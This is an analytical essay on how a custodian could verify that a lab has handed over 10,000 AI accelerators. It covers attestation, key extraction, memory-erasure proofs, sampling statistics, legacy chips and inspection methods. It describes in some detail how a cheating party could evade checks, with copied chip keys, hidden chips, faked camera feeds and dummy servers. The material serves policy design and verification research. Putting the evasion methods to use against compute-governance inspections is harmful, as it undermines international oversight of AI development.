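If the inspector recognises a substitute only half the time, the chance of missing every substitute rises to 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, and opening 45 chips brings it back below 1 per cent. The lab would be harder to catch if it cheated with just ten chips, but it would gain little, because ten H100s would need more than three years at top speed to perform 10^24 operations.

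The comparison with nuclear material fits keys less well. Stolen plutonium is missing from the store, so inspectors can detect the theft by weighing what remains. A chip is also a single physical object, but the key that identifies it can be copied. After one unnoticed extraction, a small computer with the key can answer every request in the chip's place, with valid signatures and fast replies, while the chip works somewhere else without signing anything.

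Licences wouldn't necessarily stop it. The custodian would keep issuing them for that chip's identity, and the real chip would accept them if the lab could get hold of them.

A stolen GPU key hides only one GPU, so the sampling argument still applies if inspectors can open the machines. It fails when many devices share one secret. Chuang and colleagues found an example in Secret Network, a blockchain system that relies on SGX and gives every computer that validates its transactions the same master key. By attacking one of these computers, they could obtain the key to the whole network's confidential data. A custodian that loaded one secret into all 10,000 chips would take the same risk.

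Some extractions also leave no physical trace. The Milan attack doesn't require opening the case, so a seal on the case would still be intact. A seal that inspectors attach at the handover can't show tampering from the years before it. To guard against keys copied in that period, the custodian needs to replace the keys it can, as it could with Intel's processors, and examine a sample of the accelerators whose keys it can't replace.

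Tampering could also go unnoticed until an inspector sees the broken seal. If the chips had stayed in the lab's building and inspectors came once a month, the lab could open the enclosures just after a visit and have about 700 hours before the next. At top speed, 10,000 chips could complete about 25 training runs of 10^24 operations each in that time. Cameras that send pictures to the custodian would shorten the delay to minutes, but this would help only if someone could then get into the building and stop the chips.

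Petrie and Aarne similarly consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what chips have done, but want tamper response for any promise about what chips will do. A former holder that keeps the chips in its building is making a promise about what they will do, and no accelerator on sale is known to have an enclosure that would enforce it. If the chips have moved, the custodian can use simpler tests. It can open a sample and give every machine a job too demanding for a small computer with a stolen key to finish in time. A foreign government that receives only signed reports cannot tell that computer from an H100, so it would need its own inspectors in the room or a reason to trust the custodian's inspectors.

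## What can be done about chips made without these features?

The 10,000 accelerators in the hypothetical transfer already exist, as do millions of others, so features that manufacturers might add to future chips would not help with them. A legacy chip is one made without the security features that a given check requires, so the same chip can be a legacy chip for one check but not for another. An H100, for example, can sign an attestation report but cannot store a new owner's key.

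### Which chips have which features?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates how many AI chips each maker has sold. It converts these counts into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.5. Its figures for 2022 to late 2025 add up to about 18.1 million H100-equivalents.

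| Chips | Share of the total | Signed report from the chip | Encrypted links between chips | Timed location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | 2% | No | No | Nvidia was exploring it |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | 26% | Yes | No | Rudimentary version on the H100 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 35% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google TPU | 17% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 10% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
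| AMD Instinct | 6% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Huawei Ascend | 4% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, is the clearest example of chips made without these features. Nvidia's location check relies on confidential-computing functions, according to TRT World, and those began with Hopper, the generation after Ampere. To extend the check to the A100, Nvidia would have to find another way for the chip itself to sign its replies.

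The 37 per cent from other makers is harder to judge. Google has largely not documented whether its TPUs have these features, and AMD's commitment to Caliptra may not extend to its accelerators. A verifier should probably treat all the chips marked "unclear" as legacy chips until their makers document that they have the features. This matters more as Google's output grows. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about two-thirds of Google's three-year total in the table.

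On these figures, about 61 per cent of the compute is in chips that can sign a report, assuming that the Hopper versions Nvidia made for China have the same security functions. About 35 per cent is in chips that can also encrypt the links between them. No accelerator, including the newest, is known to have an operating licence that a custodian could control, a transferable owner's key or a tamper-responsive enclosure.

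The estimates are rough. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two, and its *AI Chip Sales* describes the Nvidia figures as the most reliable and the Amazon figures as the least. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The total also leaves out A100s sold before 2022 and includes chips that owners have since retired.

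### What can a software update add?

An update can add some features to an existing chip, usually in a weaker form than new silicon would allow.

| Feature | What an update could provide | What needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Signed replies, if the chip already has a suitable key | A key better protected against physical extraction |
| Operating licence | A firmware check that stops the chip when its licence runs out | Thousands of separate checks spread across the chip |
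| Metering | Readings from existing debugging counters | Counters that resist tampering |
| Owner's key | Probably nothing on current accelerators | Spare fuses and start-up code that can change owners |

Only the manufacturer can sign such a firmware update, so it has to be willing to keep supporting an old generation of chips. Someone also has to install the update. A custodian could update the 10,000 chips it received, but if the lab had hidden another 2,000, the lab would leave the old firmware on those. So an update can improve the evidence about declared chips, but it can't stop the lab from using hidden ones.

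### How long would new features take?

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that these would take another 4 years to become widespread. If the work began in January 2027, the first chips with these mechanisms would appear between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. They would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

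A device placed beside the chip could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If production and installation took another year, the devices could be in use by the end of 2029. Harack and colleagues are similarly optimistic about adding special-purpose verification hardware to data centres. They say states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

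These estimates assume that somebody is doing the work. Aarne and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, published them in 2024, and nobody has reported a secure version of either approach since, so most of the development time is probably still ahead.

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes it practical to require a feature in every new one. Ansari adds that this concentration is declining and may last only about as long as it would take to develop and deploy the feature.

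### How quickly would legacy chips become a small share?

Suppose that from some date every new chip has the required feature. If the world's total stock of AI compute grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the legacy share, before any retirements, is

legacy share = 1 ÷ g^t

In early 2026, Epoch AI used quarterly sales to estimate growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October, it estimated that growth in quarterly sales had slowed from roughly 6 times in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. In November, it reported that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

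At that rate, 18.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to about 47 million by the end of 2026. The next table assumes that every chip sold after 2026 has the feature and that every chip works for exactly five years. Epoch thinks the typical lifespan is between three and six years.

| Years after the change | Legacy share if the stock grows 2.6 times a year | Legacy share if it grows 1.5 times a year | Legacy compute still working, in H100-equivalents |
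|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 47 million |
| 1 | 38% | 67% | 46 million |
| 2 | 15% | 44% | 45 million |
| 3 | 6% | 30% | 40 million |
| 4 | 2% | 20% | 29 million |

Legacy chips' share of the total falls quickly because so much new compute is added. The amount of old compute hardly falls at first, because chips leave the stock only when they fail or their owners retire them. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, about 62 per cent of it is less than a year old when the change takes effect, and those chips would still be working four years later. Legacy chips would then be only 2 per cent of the total, but they would have 2,900 times the computing power of the hypothetical transfer.

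For a ban on training runs above a fixed size, the amount of old compute matters more than its share of all compute. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 281,000 H100-hours at top speed, so 32 missed H100s could complete one in a year, no matter how many newer chips there were. Harack and colleagues also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that better algorithms could greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do, which would make old chips more dangerous over time.

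#### When some new chips lack the feature

The formula is too optimistic if manufacturers keep selling old designs, as Nvidia did after it began shipping Blackwell chips in late 2024. By then, it had sold about 3.5 million H100-equivalents of earlier chips since 2022, according to Epoch's figures. By late October 2025, its total had reached 11.4 million. Earlier generations would have made up 30 per cent of that total if Nvidia had sold only Blackwell chips in between, but they made up 44 per cent because it also sold another 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips.

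Some manufacturers might never add the feature. If a fraction p of new compute has it, the legacy share becomes

legacy share = (1 − p) + p ÷ g^t

If only Nvidia adopted the feature and kept its 63 per cent of sales, 38 per cent of the world's compute would still lack it after four years of growth at 2.6 times a year. If every maker except Huawei adopted it, about 6 per cent would lack it. In both cases the amount of compute without the feature would keep growing, so persuading the remaining makers to adopt it would achieve more than waiting for old chips to wear out.

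#### The cost of a late start

While engineers develop the feature, manufacturers will keep selling chips without it. If the stock of those chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about four times as large after 18 months of development and 46 times as large after four years. Growth may well slow, but even at 1.5-fold a year the stock would be five times as large after four years. This is a strong reason to work on devices that can be fitted to existing chips instead of relying on new chips.

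### Options for the old chips

With any of the options below, a chip that the parties miss can still compute at full speed. If the lab had hidden 2,000 H100s, it could use them to complete a run of 10^24 operations in about six days.

| Option | What it proves about the handover | Cost for 10,000 H100s | If some chips are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard devices beside the chips | The chips ran only jobs the custodian signed, if nobody bypassed the devices | Up to about $50 million | Missed chips run freely, but guarded ones can refuse to work with them |
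| Watched buildings | The declared chips are there and have not left | Inspectors, cameras and perhaps moving the chips | Any large group of chips elsewhere is evidence of cheating |
| Limits on connections | Nothing about who is in control | Network changes, and the loss of very large training runs | Missed chips can work together without limits |
| Buy-back | That a sale took place | About $250 million at new prices | Holders who refuse to sell keep full use of their chips |
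| Destruction | Nobody can use those chips again | The full value of the chips | Any survivor is evidence of cheating, if the agreement covers every chip |
| Waiting | Nothing until the chips stop working | No direct cost | Missed chips run until they fail |

#### Guard devices and enclosures

A guarantee processor that controlled all of an old chip's connections could give the chip several of the missing features, including licence checks and a rule against running jobs the custodian had not signed.

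The signing key belongs to the guard device, not the chip, so a technician could move an A100 into an ordinary server and leave the device behind, still signing valid messages. With an H100, the device could regularly request a signed report from the chip itself. An A100 cannot produce one, so either the device would have to identify the chip another way, such as by its timing fingerprint, or a sealed enclosure would have to hold the two together.

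The device for the 2024 demonstration was expected to cost at most $5,000. At that price, one device for each chip in the transfer would cost $50 million in total, or about 16 per cent of the price of the chips with their servers. A device would cost roughly 40 per cent as much as an A100, which sold for about $12,000. A secure product might cost more than the demonstration device, although mass production would lower the price.

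Fitting devices to 10,000 chips is a modest project, but fitting them to every old chip would take work on an industrial scale. Nvidia has sold about 5.9 million Hopper chips by Epoch's count, including the versions for China. To equip them all in a year, factories would have to make about 16,000 devices a day, and installers would have to reach every chip.

#### Watched buildings

Inspectors could start work without new hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe how they would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips do not leave. The method works equally well for an A100, a TPU or an Ascend chip, because it does not depend on any feature of the chip.

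Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites are also growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3x a year.

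Monitoring chips where they are would usually be easier than moving them. Epoch estimates that a data centre draws about twice the maximum power of its chips, so housing every Hopper chip in new buildings would take roughly 7 gigawatts. Chips held by smaller owners would be harder to monitor. If these owners still hold 29 per cent of the stock, they have nearly 14 million H100-equivalents spread among many companies, universities and governments. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several could be used together for one training run.

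Cameras show where chips are but not who is sending them work. To check for exclusive control, inspectors would also have to trace the cables leaving the building and confirm that they all pass through the custodian's equipment. A large advantage of this approach is that inspectors looking for hidden chips don't need to work out who controls the ones they find. If an agreement requires all large groups of accelerators to be in registered buildings, any such group found elsewhere is a violation.

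#### Limits on connections

Parties could use ordinary network equipment to limit old chips' connections, without the encryption that fixed sets would need. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger volumes of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access for inspectors.

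The transfer would form about 78 such groups. One group could still complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 91 days at top speed, so the limit would need other checks to enforce the draft treaty's threshold. The limit would make a much larger run harder, but low-communication training reduces that difficulty. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency.

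#### Buy-back

There appears to be no published plan for buying back AI chips, but sale prices give an idea of the cost. Epoch uses an average of $25,000 for an H100 without its server, so 10,000 new ones would cost $250 million. At Epoch's prices, the roughly one million Ampere chips sold since 2022 cost about $12 billion, and the Hopper chips cost about $129 billion. The Ampere chips provide less than 2 per cent of the compute in Epoch's count. Used chips should be cheaper, although a large buyer would push their price up.

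Buying a chip doesn't prove that the seller has lost control of it. The buyer would have to replace credentials and check for copied keys, just as a custodian would after a free transfer. But paying for chips gives owners a reason to come forward, and each sale links a serial number to a seller. Those records would help a verifier narrow its search for the remaining chips.

The holders who worry a verifier most are the least likely to sell. A lab that secretly kept 2,000 chips wants the computing power, and it could not offer them for sale without revealing that it had lied. Owners of smuggled chips would also reveal wrongdoing by selling, so they would probably want an amnesty as well as a good price. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. At $31,250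 for each chip and its share of a server, the difference would buy about 100,000 H100s.

#### Destruction

Destroying a chip is the most convincing way to give it up. Nobody can use a shredded accelerator, even with a copied key. But the custodian gets nothing, so destruction suits an agreement to reduce compute better than one to transfer it.

Witnesses would need to know that the chips being destroyed still worked. Accelerators fail in ordinary use, so a lab could save its broken ones, shred those, and keep the working ones. Each chip should therefore complete a demanding job just before it is destroyed, and sign a report if it can. Inspectors would then have to keep it in sight until it reached the shredder.

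The parties could destroy only the oldest chips, which cost less to give up. At their rated speeds, an A100 needs about 2.7 times as much power as a B200 for the same amount of 8-bit computing, so an owner with limited electricity might already want to replace its A100s. But chips from the A100's generation, Ampere, are such a small part of the stock that destroying all of them would hardly change the total.

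#### Waiting

Waiting for chips with these features helps only if the handover can also be delayed. A lab that gives up its compute in 2027 will hand over chips that exist by then, and better-protected chips elsewhere would not show whether the lab still had access to the ones it handed over.

Retired chips may also still work. Owners often replace hardware because newer chips do more with the same electricity, and they can sell the old hardware. A former holder that wants to train a model in secret may not care about its electricity bill and could run those chips for years after a commercial owner would have stopped using them. A verifier should keep a retired chip on the register until somebody has destroyed it or inspectors have confirmed that it no longer works.

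## What would a checked handover look like, and how much would it prove?

No single check covers all five claims in the lab's announcement, so a custodian would have to combine several. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for handing over AI chips. The procedure below combines parts that researchers proposed for other purposes, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Claim it supports | Who the verifier still has to trust |
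|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the list of chips | These are the declared chips; no chips were kept back | Nvidia and its resellers, for complete sales records |
| 2. Collect a signed report from every chip | These are the declared chips | Nvidia, as issuer of the certificates |
| 3. Cut outside connections | Only the custodian can command them | Whoever traces the cables |
| 4. Erase storage and reinstall firmware | They run only the custodian's software | Nvidia and the other firmware makers |
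| 5. Replace owner keys and management credentials | Only the custodian can command them | The firmware makers, which keep their signing keys |
| 6. Collect signed reports again | They run only the custodian's software | Nvidia and the maker of the server's processor |
| 7. Time the chips' replies | The chips are where they should be | Whoever runs the landmarks |
| 8. Begin the custodian's operating licences | Only the custodian can command them | The maker of the licensing firmware |
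| 9. Recheck chips at random | All of the above except that no chips were kept back | The inspectors |

Today's H100s have neither operating licences nor owner keys, so the custodian would have to skip step 8 and could replace only the management credentials in step 5. For legacy chips that cannot sign reports, such as the A100, the custodian would also have to skip steps 2 and 6.

The custodian cuts the connections before erasing anything because a connected server could send its old contents elsewhere and fetch them back later. The custodian sets new passwords only after the erasure because software left by the lab could otherwise record them.

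### The list and the cables

The list would give each chip's serial number and public identity key, and both parties would sign it. The verifier would then compare it with sales records. If the lab had bought 12,000 chips and listed 10,000, it might say the other 2,000 had broken.

That would be hard to believe. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, 12,000 chips would lose about 54 a year. The rate is imprecise because it is based on about five replacements a year, but even five times as many failures would account for only about 800 chips in three years. The lab should also have to produce the broken chips.

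Shipping the servers cuts their connections, and the custodian can then choose which cables to plug back in. If the chips stay where they are, someone has to trace every cable. Either way, the custodian needs at least one working connection to send jobs and receive results, and the former holder might try to use it.

Cankaya and colleagues designed their recording device for connections like this. A tap on each cable computes hashes of everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A separate gateway removes signals that the hashes would miss, such as information hidden in the timing of messages. A former holder running a secret job would have trouble getting the results out through a tapped cable without leaving a record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

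### Proving that a device is empty

The custodian can't rely on a server's own report that it has erased itself, because software left by the lab could report success and erase nothing. A proof of secure erasure doesn't require trusting the device's software. The verifier makes the device fill its memory with data the verifier has chosen, leaving no room for anything else, then checks that the data is there.

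Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe the simplest version:

1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything to store it all.
2. The verifier asks for a block from a randomly chosen position and times the reply.
3. It repeats this many times, and accepts the proof only if every block is correct and arrives within the time limit.

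Suppose the device secretly keeps a fraction x of its memory for old data. It is then missing that fraction of the verifier's data, and the chance that it answers r requests correctly is about

(1 − x)^r

If the device keeps 1 per cent, 300 requests will expose it about 95 per cent of the time. With 100,000 requests, which take less than two minutes at a millisecond each, the verifier would almost certainly catch a device that kept only 0.01 per cent.

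The time limit prevents the device from getting the answers elsewhere. Earlier protocols required the verifier to isolate the device completely, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues prove that complete isolation is unnecessary if every outside helper is too far away to reply in time. They wrote their protocols for small, cheap devices such as internet-connected sensors, which often have no secure hardware. The protocols use no secret key, so a lab that had extracted a chip's key would gain no advantage. But they don't identify the device, so the verifier has to do that some other way, such as by looking at it.

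The lab's disks might also hold valuable models that it would want to make unrecoverable, even with forensic equipment. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish this kind of erasure from what their proof-of-erasure protocols show, which is only that a device has filled its memory with new data. It may be simplest for both parties if the lab removes and shreds its disks and the custodian fits new ones.

#### Generating the data on the device

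Sending the data can take a long time. samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes* that a rack of recent Nvidia servers has about 500 terabytes of storage, which would take two to three hours to fill over a connection of 400 gigabits a second. Bursuc and colleagues' other protocols avoid this by sending only a short random number, called a seed, which the device uses to compute the data.

The difficulty is that a cheating device could then delete some of the data and recompute it when asked. To prevent this, the protocol computes each block, or label, from several earlier ones:

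L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are the positions of the earlier labels. A device that deleted a label would have to recompute a long chain of others to get it back. The protocol is secure if

q < γ

where q is the number of hashes the device can compute within the time limit and γ is the smallest number it needs to restore a missing label.

### Has anyone tested this on GPUs?

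Amodo Design, the company that produced *Memory Wipes*, tried Bursuc and colleagues' method on a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) and on a server with Nvidia H200s. On the Pi, it erased an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory.

On the larger server, the processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond the team assumed for a reply. The team therefore set γ at 65,536. Only labels that are hard to recompute count, so the device has to calculate many more than it stores. Filling 130 gibibytes in one piece would have taken about 9.1 trillion hashes, or more than 60 hours. Dividing the memory into small chunks made filling it much faster. samdorey scaled up the results and estimates 43 minutes for the memory in one unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, but nobody has run that test. An earlier version of the results also left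 out part of the security requirement and had to be corrected.

Disks are much slower. The team's one-terabyte drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full write. At that speed, erasing the 15 terabytes in a GB200 unit would take more than 24 hours. If the custodian kept the lab's disks and each server took as long, the custodian could erase the servers in batches of 50 a day and finish all 1,250 in 25 days.

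The tests leave several gaps that matter in a handover:

- **Some memory stays in use.** The program that does the erasing needs somewhere to run. Samdorey expects the part that can't be erased to be under one gibibyte but says more work is needed to include the GPU's drivers. A large AI model would not fit in that space, but a program that gives the former holder a way in easily would.
- **Other devices have memory too.** The experiments did not cover network switches, and how to erase those is still an open question. Nor does filling a server's main memory and disks replace the firmware stored in its smaller components.
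- **Neighbouring servers can help one another.** If the custodian erases one server at a time while they are connected, software can move old data between them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives about 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read a server's own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server. He knows of no demonstration that can tell the two apart over a network.

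Step 3 has to come first because of the last gap. If a verifier allowed one millisecond for each reply, a server would have plenty of time to get help from a neighbouring one. Unplugging the cables between servers prevents this, and the custodian can then erase the servers in batches.

The custodian can deal with the memory that stays in use by starting each server from a small program the custodian supplies and checking that program by attestation. Attestation identifies the software that has to stay in memory, and the erasure proof covers the rest. The custodian should also obtain firmware directly from the manufacturers and, where possible, use its own equipment to write it to the storage chips, because old firmware that the lab had altered might falsely report that it had accepted an update.

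#### Related tests

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical comparison of these protocols, run on small devices. The slower ones took several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting, and network speed mattered more than earlier theory had suggested.

Two projects tested GPUs for something close to erasure. *SAGE* (2022) times a checksum that a GPU computes over its own program. The checksum keeps the GPU busy even while it waits for data from memory, so a cheat has no idle time for extra work. But the timing runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the same server, and researchers have since extracted SGX keys. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) includes a test that checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory by measuring how fast the GPU can hash it. The test doesn't need trusted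 firmware, but it shows only that certain data is present, not that the GPU has no room for anything else.

Nvidia's chips can also clear their own memory. Gu and colleagues found that when confidential computing is on, a security processor on the chip does this in response to signed commands, which someone who controls the host cannot alter. This protects one cloud customer's data from the next, but the custodian has to trust Nvidia's driver and firmware to clear the memory.

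### New credentials and second reports

Once the servers are empty, the custodian replaces the passwords and keys on the management computers, hypervisors and scheduler. It then collects a second signed report from every chip. The 10,000 device identities should match those in step 2, since a new one would mean someone had swapped a chip. The processors' reports should also contain the hash of the custodian's software image.

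The timing checks come next, because the chips can respond to landmarks only after the custodian has reconnected them. Licences come last, because a fault in the new signing service could otherwise stop the chips while the custodian was still installing software.

### How much do 300 random checks show?

The custodian would then keep checking a random sample of chips. Each check might include opening the server, comparing the chip's timing fingerprint with the record, and giving it a job too demanding for a substitute. If a fraction f of the chips is compromised and a check recognises a compromised chip with probability d, the chance that n checks find at least one is

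1 − (1 − f × d)^n

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent, are compromised. If the test always works, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If it works half the time, the chance falls to 78 per cent:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78

The custodian would need about 600 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

| Compromised chips | Test always works | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
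|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 100 (1%) | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% | 14% | 3% |

A hundred H100s would need about 117 days at top speed to perform 10^24 operations. If the custodian made 300 new checks each month, it would complete three rounds in that time. Even the test that works half the time would then have a 99 per cent chance of finding a compromised chip.

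These figures assume that the test succeeds or fails independently on each chip, which may be wrong. Suppose the lab altered all 100 chips in the same way, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the test can't detect that alteration at all. The custodian then has at most a 50 per cent chance of finding an altered chip, however many it checks. Using several different tests would then help more than using one test more often.

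False alarms are also a problem. If a test wrongly fails one good chip in 1,000, a round of 300 checks has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that a cheat could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, while an agreement that treated every fault as a violation would soon collapse. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to investigate a failed check. Still, sampling favours the custodian if the lab wants to keep its cheating secret, because the lab has to escape detection every time.

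#### Accounting for the chips' time

A random check could find nothing wrong with a chip that the former holder had used the night before. To detect that use, the custodian could keep a record of what every chip does. Scher and Thiergart describe this as compute accounting. The verifier confirms the recorded jobs and works out whether enough chip-hours are left over for a forbidden job.

The hypothetical 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. The administrator who ran a four-hour job at night would have used 40,000 chip-hours, a sixth of that. If the custodian could confirm what the chips were doing for 98 per cent of the time, only 4,800 chip-hours a day would be unexplained, and a run of 10^24 operations would need 59 days' worth of them. Confirming the records is the hard part, because the verifier may have to rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust.

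### Chips that nobody declared

These calculations cover only the chips on the list. A hidden chip will never send a signed report, and nobody can choose it for a random check.

Nuclear inspectors have had this problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which is partly why the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a wider range of information about each country.

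*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists similar sources for AI:

- tracking chips from the factory onward;
- whistleblowers;
- records from companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment;
- satellite and aerial images, including infrared;
- comparing buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms;
- inspections of suspicious sites.

Images are most useful for large sites. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten calculate, 2,000 H100s would fit in 20 shipping containers, and the lab could put each container in a different place. Ansari says infrared images can reveal hidden data centres, but that no published study shows how often detection based on power use gives false alarms.

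Scher and Thiergart expect it to be more reliable to track chips than to search for secret buildings, partly because a few companies make all the chips. Whistleblowers could also help when the chips are widely scattered, because running many sites takes more people, any of whom might talk.

### Inspectors, cameras and return requests

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways of checking where exported chips are. They consider state-linked buyers as well as ordinary smugglers when rating effectiveness.

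| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
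| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timed location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results. The "high" rating for timed checks seems generous when the former holder is a state that has had years to extract keys. The ratings also cover only where chips are, not who controls them.

Video is cheaper than a visit, but the site's staff could replace the camera feed with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor make unexpected requests, such as for someone to hold up a code or open a particular server. For fixed cameras, they suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so anyone cheating would have to fake both the video and the scanner readings at once.

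In a random return request, the authorities name a particular chip and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby office, such as an embassy. A chip that had been secretly moved to another country would be hard to get back in time. In a handover, a rival state could ask the custodian to send chips to a neutral laboratory, which could examine them much more thoroughly than an inspector in a data centre could.

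Return requests would add little to the work of replacing failed chips, as Avellar and Grunewald think, but only if the samples are small. By their figures, a fleet of 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year, so returning 300 would mean more than six times as many removals. Returning 45 would give only a 36 per cent chance of including at least one of 100 compromised chips. Returns therefore suit a few thorough examinations, alongside a larger number of on-site checks.

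### The dummy servers

On-site inspection gets the highest rating for effectiveness, but a US criminal case shows how someone might defeat it. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee.

According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real equipment had gone to China. The dummies allegedly did not work but had manufacturer's labels and stickers with the right serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, not findings by a court.

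Anyone can copy a serial number onto a sticker, but a dummy server can't sign an attestation report. If an inspector had chosen a machine, switched it on and sent its chips a new random number, a dummy would have produced no valid reply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirming them with attestation from a running chip. They also recommend checking visitors' and staff members' credentials against a list sent in advance.

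A better dummy might contain a small computer that forwarded the inspector's request to the real chip abroad. The inspector could prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network and attaching a test computer directly to it. If that were impossible, the inspector could reject any reply that took too long. Neither precaution would expose a dummy that held the real chip's extracted key, but giving it a demanding computing job would.

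Smugglers use dummy chips to hide that the real ones have left, whereas a lab handing over its chips might deliver dummies and keep the real ones. The custodian would notice as soon as it tried to use the dummies, but a foreign government's inspectors might not notice during an afternoon visit, especially if the lab and custodian were working together.

### The same procedure in two buildings

The steps are the same whether or not the chips move, but several prove much less if the lab's technicians are still beside them.

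| Step | Chips move to the custodian's building | Chips stay in the lab's building |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | The custodian decides which cables to plug in | A technician could reconnect a cable after the inspectors leave |
| Erasing storage | The custodian can disconnect each server and replace its disks | The custodian needs staff beside the machines throughout |
| Replacing credentials | The lab would need a way in through the network | Someone at the server may be able to reset its management computer |
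| Timing replies | Can show that the chips are no longer at the lab | Shows no change |
| Operating licences, once they exist | A safeguard if the lab finds another way in | The main limit on how long the lab could use the chips |
| Random rechecks | The custodian can make them at any time | Inspectors need a right of entry that the lab can't delay |

If the chips move to the custodian's building, each step makes the procedure more reliable, because it removes something the lab might have left behind and the lab has no physical access to put it back. To keep control, the lab would then need a hidden flaw, an accomplice on the custodian's staff or help from a firmware maker. An H100 still has no owner key or licence, but the custodian's control of the building partly makes up for that.

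If the chips stay, the custodian needs continuous physical monitoring. Cankaya assumes such monitoring for any agreement between rival states and would record who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. The speaker in a FAR.AI talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending attestation across a whole data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check.

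An alarm would help only if the custodian could stop the chips before they finished a forbidden run, which could take little more than a day. Today the custodian could not stop them by letting a licence expire, so it would need its own people in the building, with control of the power.

Moving the chips matters even more to a rival state that can enter neither building. If the chips move, the rival can use its own landmarks to confirm that the replies now come from the custodian's city, unless someone has extracted the keys. If the chips stay, the replies take the same time as before and come from the same 10,000 identities. The main change the rival could see remotely would be the hash of the custodian's software in the processors' reports, which a lab that had stolen the processors' keys could forge.
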